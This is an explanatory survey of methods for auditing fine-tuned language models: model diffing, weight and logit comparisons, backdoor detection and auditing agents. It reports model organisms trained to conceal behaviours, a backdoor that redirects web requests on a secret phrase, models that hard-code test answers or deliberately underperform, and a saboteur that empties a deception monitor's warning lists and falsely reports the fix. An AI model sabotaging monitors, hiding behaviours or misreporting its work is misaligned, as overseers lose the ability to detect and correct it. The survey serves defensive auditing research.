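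A direct test could plant goals as the CoinRun experiments did, by training agents on levels where two goals always coincide. It would also need control agents trained on levels that separate the goals. The general model would watch recordings of each agent, design its own levels and name a goal. Researchers would then score that goal by how well it predicted the agent's moves in levels new to both the model and the agent. CoinRun would be a poor choice because a language model's training data probably describes the agents that ignored the coin.

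## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers often build a narrow system by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the auditor also has the original model, model diffing narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed.

Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* (2026) illustrates why comparing the two models helps. In one test, the researchers altered a model so that the indentation in its Python code switched between two spaces and four whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. An auditing agent that could query both the original and the altered model reported that one used four spaces and the other two. An agent that could query only the altered model reported that it named almost every dog and cat in its stories "Barnaby". If so, the original presumably does too. Neither agent noticed that animals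 triggered the change, but across the subtle changes the researchers tried, the agent with access to both models almost always scored higher.

### What the auditor can compare

The versions before and after fine-tuning can differ in their outputs, their activations (the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input) and their weights. The outputs can be the written answers or the probabilities used to generate them.

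| Compared | What the auditor needs | When this is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | permission to query both versions | usually, if the older version is still on offer |
| Probabilities of the next word | the full list of probabilities from both | open models, or with the developer's help |
| Activations | both sets of weights, and the means to run them | open models, or inside the company |
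| Weights | both sets of weights | as for activations, but without running the models |

### Differences in the answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave both versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group as a hypothesis. The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. This simple procedure did about as well as one that used a sparse autoencoder to compare the answers.

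Both procedures revealed that a model trained on risky financial advice had started giving harmful advice. When the hypothesis applied, it always identified the right version, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. Someone who read 20 random pairs of answers would have had about a 50% chance of seeing no examples.

Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind both failed to find the planted behaviour in the same test model, a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the answers Kempf and colleagues collected, and few of their prompts gave the model occasion to show it. Google DeepMind's agent wrote its own prompts and still missed it. The agent reported that the trained version gave shorter answers with less formatting and mentioned less often that it was an AI, and the researchers confirmed these differences in spot checks. They attribute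 the failure to the test model, because fine-tuning had changed more than its makers intended and the side effects were easier to see than the planted behaviour. An auditor looking for unintended changes would want to know about the side effects too, but they can make the important change harder to notice.

The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models, so it wasn't simply inventing them.

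### Turning activations into words

If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model's activations may shift slightly towards baking whatever it reads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for such a shift in text that has nothing to do with the training. They run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activations *h* in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. At each position *j* they average the difference:

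$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out in the average, which leaves the shift that all the texts share.

The researchers translate this shift into words in two ways. First, they prompt the model to repeat words, insert the shift into the model in place of a word, and see which words come out. Second, they scale the shift up and add it to the model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests. When they did this to a model trained to like cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response began with "a cozy cat coffee".

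The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on invented documents that stated false facts, six on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six on a game in which they kept a word secret, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a liking for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the altered answers, could send a few prompts to both versions of a model, and then described what the training had been for. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

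| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without activation differences did well only on the secret-word models, which openly described their game.

### Traces that are too easy to read

Minder and colleagues present these scores partly as a warning. Researchers often test auditing methods on models that were fine-tuned only on examples of a planted behaviour. Such fine-tuning may leave much stronger traces than ordinary training does.

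The researchers suspected that the models had overfitted. When all the training documents share a subject, a model can predict them better by always favouring that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned model then predicted its training documents less well. In two of the three models tested, it also predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting.

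Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding just 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. But the added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model.

Training a model to be a general chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Adapting a model to a professional field fell in between, leaving weak traces that the method could partly detect. Many narrow systems probably resemble this middle case, so the 91% figure is likely too optimistic for them. The same caution applies to most of the other methods below, because their test models were made in much the same way.

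### Small changes in probability

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before it chooses the next one. Fine-tuning can raise a token's score without making the token appear in an answer. To find these small changes, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's at 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts which tokens are listed most often.

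This worked better than comparing activations, both in the share of relevant tokens it found and in how well an agent performed with them. It still worked better even when the training data contained two ordinary texts for every relevant one.

The researchers also tried a harder model, which other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements, all of which appear in the planted beliefs. By the researchers' count, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52. However, they consulted the list of beliefs when making the matches, and some matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that maths is hard. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate, but would still have to discover the model's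 belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them.

The choice of text also matters. Names of colours appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, because the belief about colours applied only to answers in Spanish.

### Amplifying the change

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the same two sets of probabilities to generate text. They choose each token *x* according to

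$$\text{score}(x) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{after}}(x) - \beta\log p_{\text{before}}(x)$$

With their usual setting of *β* = 1, a token's weight is its new probability squared, divided by its old one. Suppose that "the" has a probability of 10% in both versions, while "Elena" has risen from 0.1% to 2%. The fine-tuned model would normally write "the" five times as often as "Elena". But "the" has a weight of 0.1² / 0.1 = 0.1 and "Elena" has 0.02² / 0.001 = 0.4, so "Elena" becomes four times as likely as "the". A cut-off removes tokens that have a very low probability in the fine-tuned model, which would otherwise sometimes get a large weight by chance.

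The researchers start the text with nothing, or with a single word such as "The" or "In", so they don't need to guess the subject. They tested the new method on 20 of the false-fact models from Minder and colleagues' study. For 16 of them, it recovered enough exact names, numbers or procedures to get an average grade of at least 4 out of 5. The activation method averaged 2.4 on the same scale. On the smaller models, the activation method took 48 minutes, while the new method took 17 seconds.

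The generated texts kept mentioning a fictional Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was variously an expert on cakes, drug approval, computer code, Kansas politics and Roman concrete. A language model had written the training documents and reused her so often that she appeared in between 25% and 56% of the documents in four of the five sets. She is a rare example of an audit finding something that the researchers had not planned to teach the models. However, how often she appears in the recovered texts is an unreliable guide to how often she appears in the training data. For the cake models, she was in 49% of the recovered texts but only 0.5% of the training documents.

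*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a test set of 56 language models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies a similar form of contrastive decoding to these models. The method also works without the original model, using a reference model with a safety prompt for the comparison. The paper reports that this did as well as its other method, which edits the weights.

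### Keeping the strongest part of the weight change

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the change, Δ*W*, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into simpler parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$$

Each part of a matrix's change responds to one input pattern *v* and writes one output pattern *u*, with strength *σ*. The ICML paper's method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the first part of each matrix's change and adds it to the original model.

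*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the weight changes from fine-tuning into components. In AuditBench models, the first component is often much stronger than the rest. The researchers guessed that it holds the hidden behaviour and that weaker components hold the training not to confess, so removing the weaker ones might make the model confess. They call this speculative, and the results don't confirm it. They gave each truncated model 15 prompts inviting a confession, and GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour.

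One of the ten guesses was right for 85% to 98% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, depending on the kind of training, but for only 18% to 38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. This is probably partly because the documents put the behaviour into words. Before being trained not to confess, 59% of the document-trained models admitted to their behaviour when asked, compared with 10.5% of the others. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an auditor would have to test and reject up to nine wrong ones.

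The method suits a model with a single hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 false beliefs, keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three of the beliefs.

*Weight Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* uses the strongest components of the weight change from fine-tuning to monitor a deployed model. It reports that checking for activations that align with these components can detect almost every use of a backdoor.

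### Reviewing an update from one page

A team that receives a fine-tuned model from a supplier needs to know whether it does anything they didn't ask for. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) calls this task "update review" and tests whether a language model can do it from the weight change alone.

Bulut had trained the model under review, Gemma 3 270M (about 270 million parameters), to write code for web requests. Some updates contained a backdoor. If the task included a secret phrase, such as "This is for the Beech trial", the code sent its request to a host whose name ended in "invalid" instead of "test". An attacker could use such a change to steal data. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because they don't include the phrase.

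A fixed script turns the weight change into a page with two tables of 40 rows each. One table uses singular value decomposition to list tokens that line up with the strongest parts of the change in each layer. The other is easier to interpret. Gemma uses the same vector *e* to represent a token when reading it and to score it as the next token to write. The script feeds the vector for a token *t* into the last processing block of the old and new models, takes the difference, and scores it against every token *v* in the vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, the calculation is

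$$d(t) = \text{block}_{\text{after}}(e_t) - \text{block}_{\text{before}}(e_t), \qquad s_v = e_v \cdot d(t)$$

A high score *s<sub>v</sub>* means that the update pushes the model towards *v* where it is about to write *t*. On the page for one backdoored update, the five most strongly raised tokens for "test" were all forms of "invalid". Any fine-tuning changes many tokens a little, so Bulut had also made 22 clean updates for comparison. According to the page, none of them had raised "invalid" for "test".

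GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, then read the page, the brief and six example tasks. It estimated the probability that the update did something security-relevant that the brief didn't cover, and Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). At that rate, most flags would be false if fewer than about one update in 40 had a backdoor. Astra detected 11 of 16 backdoored updates when only 4% of the training examples contained the backdoor. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47. When the same number of other rows were deleted instead, it flagged 41, so its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect.

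In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights themselves and let it write its own analysis code. The language model flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models. It often noticed the changed output but wouldn't call it a backdoor without finding the trigger. The later prompt told Astra not to guess at a trigger, which the page can't show.

### Why the brief decides

The weights can't show whether a redirect is an attack, because a company moving its services to a new domain might pay a supplier to make this change. Bulut therefore had Astra review the same 47 updates with different briefs.

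| What the brief allowed | Backdoored updates flagged |
|---|---|
| No change to where requests go | 40 of 47 |
| Redirects to "invalid" | 1 of 47 |
| Redirects to "example" | 42 of 47 |

In one case, Astra reported the same redirect under the first two briefs, but its estimated probability of a problem fell from 93% under the first to 5% under the second. The third brief permitted a different redirect, and Astra still treated the change as a problem, which shows that it was checking which redirect the team had allowed. It also flagged none of 16 updates with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable.

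The brief also made the task easier. Its strictest version said that the update should not change which hosts requests go to, and that was where the backdoor was. A real brief might not mention the behavior that goes wrong.

### What the page misses

The page worked for the kind of flaw Bulut had designed it around. Astra flagged 14 of the 16 updates that redirected to a new destination, but only 6 of the 15 that added an extra request and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the host name. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and Astra flagged 2 of the 16 updates containing them.

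It is also hard to tell how much of the result is due to Astra and how much to the page. Bulut wrote a short script that flags a page if a token from a host name or path strongly raises a word that the example answers don't contain. The script also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, along with 26 of the 320 clean ones. Averaged over all the kinds of review, the script was right 88.8% of the time and Astra 92.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

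Astra adapted better than the script to a different model. In a small test on a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Astra flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script flagged 17 of the clean ones. But an even simpler script also made no mistakes on Gemma. It had caught nothing on the smaller model, so someone who had to choose a script in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

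Running the model was at least as effective as reading its weights. Bulut's alternative runs both versions of the model on the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely. This takes twelve runs and doesn't use the secret phrase. Astra reviewed these lists with the same prompt.

| Updates flagged | Page from the weights | Page from the outputs |
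|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers trained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

An adapter, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small change to add to some of them. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention parts of each layer. The clearer of the two tables was empty because it is computed from only the final block, which had not changed. The failure therefore comes from this page and doesn't mean that adapters are unreadable. AuditBench's models are adapters too, and truncating their weight changes revealed many of the hidden behaviours, but that method also requires running the model.

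The outputs revealed the backdoor because, even without the secret phrase, the update made "invalid" more likely where "test" belonged, though rarely likely enough to change the answer. An attacker who knew about these checks might train the model to remove this effect, or choose weights that produce misleading words. Bulut didn't test either possibility.

### Models that describe their own changes

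In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to report how fine-tuning had changed them. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions. When they attached it to one of the remaining 100 and asked what topic the model had been trained on, the model usually named the right one, even though the prompt didn't include the code.

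They did the same with versions trained on news stories, where the adapter had to produce the headline behind the stories. The table gives the average grades, on a scale of 1 to 5, for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| | Hidden topics | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless on the other kind of change. The topic adapter did work on a new kind of trigger, an invisible character in the prompt, and scored 4.66. But when the researchers trained an adapter to report the secret code itself, it got none of 100 right on any of the five models. They suggest that working backwards to a trigger may be harder than recognising the behaviour it causes.

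An auditor would therefore need thousands of examples of the kind of change they were looking for. That might be practical for a company that reviews many similar updates, but it wouldn't help find a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. Goel and colleagues hope that more varied training would make the adapters more general.

### Flaws that a comparison leaves out

A comparison can't reveal a flaw that both versions share. For example, some of Christian and colleagues' reward models inherited a preference for words about relationships from Gemma, so comparing them with Gemma wouldn't expose it. Bulut's method also assumes that the team trusts the original model.

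Comparing a model with an earlier version can extend the search to more of its training. When Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with versions from before any chat training, the agent's grades hardly changed, even though the difference now included all of that training. The method still worked because the last stage of training was narrow and left much stronger traces than the rest. It would probably have missed a flaw that came from the chat training, mixed in with thousands of other lessons.

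Classifiers present a further difficulty. A pneumonia classifier often starts as a network that recognises everyday objects, so everything it has learned about X-rays is new. Subtracting the old network therefore leaves the signs of disease mixed with the metal token. A better comparison would be with a second classifier trained on data without the shortcut. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* studies pairs of this kind. One team trains two similar image networks, only one of them on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tries to identify that one. Bulut's 22 clean updates serve a similar purpose by showing what normal training changes. Both approaches need clean training data, which the hospitals' X-rays could not have provided until someone noticed the problem.

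## Sending an agent to question a fine-tuned language model

An auditor can question a language model even without an earlier version to compare it with. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents on this task by training a model to behave oddly in a specific way and then asking an agent to work out what the training changed.

These tests resemble an audit of a narrow system in some respects. The target has an implanted behaviour that the researchers know, and the agent has to find it unaided among many harmless ones. But a language model may simply disclose the behaviour when questioned, so researchers usually also train it to deny having it. Results about how agents search and interpret the evidence probably apply to an X-ray classifier too, but results about getting past denials don't, because a classifier only returns a number.

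### A model that exploits reward-model errors

The best-known test is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Their target was a language model that, like the one in the Diff Mining tests, held 52 false beliefs about reward models. It learned them from invented documents describing biases such as a preference for answers with unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations. Further training taught the model to exploit these supposed biases. One of the 52 was a strong dislike of answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training, so concealing the objective was also a way to score highly.

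Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had trained it to do. Three of them found the objective.

Listing the model's odd habits would not have been enough. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, but left five of the biases out of the second stage. The finished model exploited those five too, so "do whatever reward models score highly" predicts its behaviour better than a list of the habits it practised.

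An automated questioner almost never got the replication to mention reward-model biases, even when the questioner had been told the hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had found two ways around such denials in their model, but neither worked on the replication. Having their model write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4%.

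One sparse autoencoder feature offered a possible lead because it became active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as recommending films and telling people to vote. But in the original Llama, that feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning might have ignored it. The researchers ran no auditing game on the replication, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

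### Replacing the teams with an agent

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic built an agent that could play repeatedly. The agent could chat with the target, search the target's training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something readable. Under realistic conditions, a single run found the objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick to its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

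According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on this work, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the second agent starts from ten reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right about 75% of the time. The pooled rate is well below that, so either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or the second agent often failed to recognise a correct report.

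Boyer also lists some failures that seem unlike a human's. The agents didn't page through their search results, and they lost track of their tasks during runs that lasted three to eight hours. In a separate test of ten implanted behaviours, where the agent could only converse with the models, it failed to identify one that hard-coded the answers to programming tests and another that deliberately did poor research. Anthropic's researchers had also used the auditing game to develop the agent, so its scores in that game may overstate its ability.

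### What the training data gave away

Anthropic published the record of one run, which shows how much an agent can learn by searching the training data. In its first 30 turns, the agent chatted with the model and attributed its odd habits to a commercial bias. At turn 126 it searched the training data and got more than 175 matches, including a fictional Oxford study of reward-model biases. By turn 132 it attributed the habits instead to training on invented research documents. A later search by meaning rather than exact words turned up descriptions of more than 25 further behaviours.

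The agent could have stopped soon after turn 132, but it continued to turn 780. It noticed the same habits in conversations about beekeeping and sewing, which it thought no study of reward models would cover. It concluded with 95% confidence that the model had been trained on coordinated fabrications about many fields. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned its habits well enough to apply them anywhere, just as the replication used biases it had never practised exploiting.

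The final report listed 139 behaviours, far more than the 52 biases in the documents. One was a preference for long answers, which is common in language models. As with Astra's reports on the stroke models, someone would have to check a long list to find which items mattered.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Finding out which tools help in general requires testing them on more than one target. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another writes exploitable flaws into reward functions.

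The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated answers that did not reveal the behaviour. In Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learned from examples of confessions to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of implanting them and the two ways of training against confession produced 56 target models.

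The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The researchers told it to identify the planted behaviour. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and a second model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 runs.

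With ten guesses, an agent that had learned nothing about its target could get credit for listing common faults, such as flattery or agreeing with the user too readily. As in the tests of SAIA, there were also no clean controls, so the scores are good for comparing tools but don't measure false alarms.

### Letting a program ask the questions

Three of the tools bypass the target's usual way of answering. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's message instead of the reply. Text completion gives it plain text to continue, without the conversation format.

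Each of these had a plain version, in which the agent wrote every input itself, and a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs. A program then ran the target on all of these inputs, and the agent received all the results. The agent could give the second model a hint about what to try.

| Tool added to chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
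| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain tools added nothing, although they query the target in the same three ways as the scaffolded tools. The improvement came from having a program run a large and varied set of inputs. Liu and Yang recommended a similar division of labour after their stroke audit.

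Petri turns short instructions into long test conversations, and its 106 standard instructions mostly concern serious sabotage. Giving the agent Petri's transcripts changed which behaviours it found more than how many it found. It identified the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it only chatted with them. But it identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 runs, down from 60.

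Five of the tools were white-box. Two steer the target by adding a fixed direction to its activations. One steers it towards honesty, and the other towards the state it is in when prefilled text makes it confess. A third tool lists active features from a sparse autoencoder, and a fourth, the logit lens, shows which words a middle layer would predict. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's activations in words.

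Some of these tools can make a big difference to a particular audit. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the model that had learned this behaviour from documents and had also undergone SFT, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. The agent succeeded in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance, and in 14 with the activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 with scaffolded text completion, neither of which used access to activations.

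### The model that flattered Anthropic researchers

The behaviour called Contextual Optimism shows why the choice of input matters. The target gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An agent that asks for feedback as an ordinary user will see nothing wrong, however many times it asks. With chat alone, the agent rarely found this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped.

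Scaffolded user sampling led the agent to the favouritism. The second model wrote a range of settings for a conversation, and the target had to write the user's message for each. Several of these invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, which was odd enough that the agent tested it. It asked for feedback as someone from Anthropic and then as someone from another AI company, and compared the answers. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations, both after SFT.

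This works even on a model trained on conversations, which is slightly surprising because that training scored only the assistant's replies and never directly taught the model to write such users' messages. The model seems to have learned what kind of user it usually replied to anyway.

A classifier can't write its own inputs, so this trick has no direct equivalent for most narrow systems. The nearest substitute is reading the training data. Someone who read a sample of those conversations would probably have noticed all the Anthropic researchers too.

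### Evidence the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a fixed set of the tool's outputs pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One problem is that agents make too few calls. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On models trained on documents, the scaffolded version reliably reveals behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often supplying words that the target would probably have begun with anyway.

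Agents also mistake irrelevant output for evidence. A target steered towards honesty often confesses to faults it doesn't have, and the agent then spends its time investigating them. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering by 11.

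Even when an agent sees the evidence, it can fail to form the right hypothesis. One target writes code that passes the tests for an impossible problem by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder returned a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

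This last failure matters most for narrow systems because better tools may not fix it. In the test without the agent, the judge knew the planted behaviour and only had to recognise evidence for it, whereas an auditor has to think of the behaviour first. GPT-4 had the same difficulty in the FIND experiments and did much better when given example words to start from.

Scaffolding mainly fixes the first problem. A stronger auditor might reduce all three, since Haiku 4.5 is far behind current models.

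### How training changes the difficulty

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the second group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no added tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

White-box tools helped only on the easiest group. The table gives the average change for the five tools compared with chat alone.

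| Learned the behaviour from | Trained not to confess with | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| documents | SFT | up 6.7 points |
| conversations | SFT | less than 1 point |
| documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
| conversations | KTO | down 3.8 points |

Even scaffolded text completion succeeded mainly on the document-trained models, in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. When a document-trained model continues plain text, it can simply repeat the descriptions in its documents. Narrow systems are trained on examples, not on descriptions of their own faults, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to auditing them.

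Sheshadri and colleagues trained the targets only to resist questioning, but this weakened tools for reading activations about as much as tools for questioning the targets. One reader who commented on their announcement found this especially discouraging. Another agreed that it counts against current methods but thought much better ones may exist, since researchers have explored few of the possibilities.

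### A flaw that nobody planted

Some of AuditBench's models had an accidental fault that made them continue writing after they finished an answer and invent a reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones. The fault appeared in 2,240 of them, about a fifth, and all but 5 of those came from models trained with KTO.

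The researchers traced the fault to a mistake in the KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, so the figures here differ slightly from those in Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier announcement, where chat alone succeeded about 37% of the time. They then tested the worst model on 20 prompts, half from conversations in which the fault had occurred and half on unrelated topics. The fault rate fell from 66.3% before the correction to 0.6% after it, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

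In this case, a general model found an unintended behaviour and people traced it to the training data. The fault was easy to find because it was frequent and plainly visible in the text. The scan also flagged other unplanned behaviours, but the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further samples.

Some targets may also show their trained behaviour less often than their makers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If an auditor fails on one of the other six, the target may be as much the reason as the auditor. The main results come from the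 larger Llama versions, so they don't depend on these models.

### Better tools and stronger auditors

Honesty steering did very badly in AuditBench, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) retested it with a new way of applying the steering direction and new examples for calculating it. On the models trained on documents, the agent's success rate rose to between 83% and 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool. One version's poor result is therefore weak evidence against the whole approach. However, scaffolded text completion had already reached 83% to 87% on the same kinds of target without access to the weights, and the new test left out the harder models trained on conversations.

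Another recent tool trains a language model to explain its own activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes using it on an accidental fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the tool's success rate in an auditing game at 12% to 15%, which is low but four to five times the rate of the methods it was compared with.

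It is less clear that such tools help with ordinary behaviours that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviours in a model's normal responses and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma made a coding mistake that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. The system can test this explanation by renaming the parameters and counting how often the mistake recurs in 30 responses.

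They then asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Some agents read only the transcript, while others could also make five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

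The reason is that a model can encode a cue without relying on it. The tools' output usually included the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but it almost never included a causal link between them, so the agent had to guess. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the behaviours they tested were mostly simple, and that the tools may be more useful for problems such as deliberate concealment. Still, an auditor who can edit an input and run the target again can test directly whether the cue causes the behaviour.

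### Catching an overt saboteur

The tests so far measure whether an agent can name a behaviour it knows is there. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit could tell bad models from good ones. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide the sabotage, and included two benign versions as controls.

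An auditing agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the five models, based on some 700 instructions. In one conversation, it asked a saboteur to repair a program that monitored other AI models for signs of deception but kept running out of memory. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs, which left the program unable to detect anything, and reported that the problem was fixed.

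A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly, which coin flips would do one time in 32. He estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and a less than 50% chance for each benign model.

On its own, the agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left it out of its overall reports on the other two, whose average scores looked like those of the benign models. Averages easily hide rare events. If 1% of conversations score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.08. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores, which takes little effort and is worth doing in any audit that produces thousands of results.

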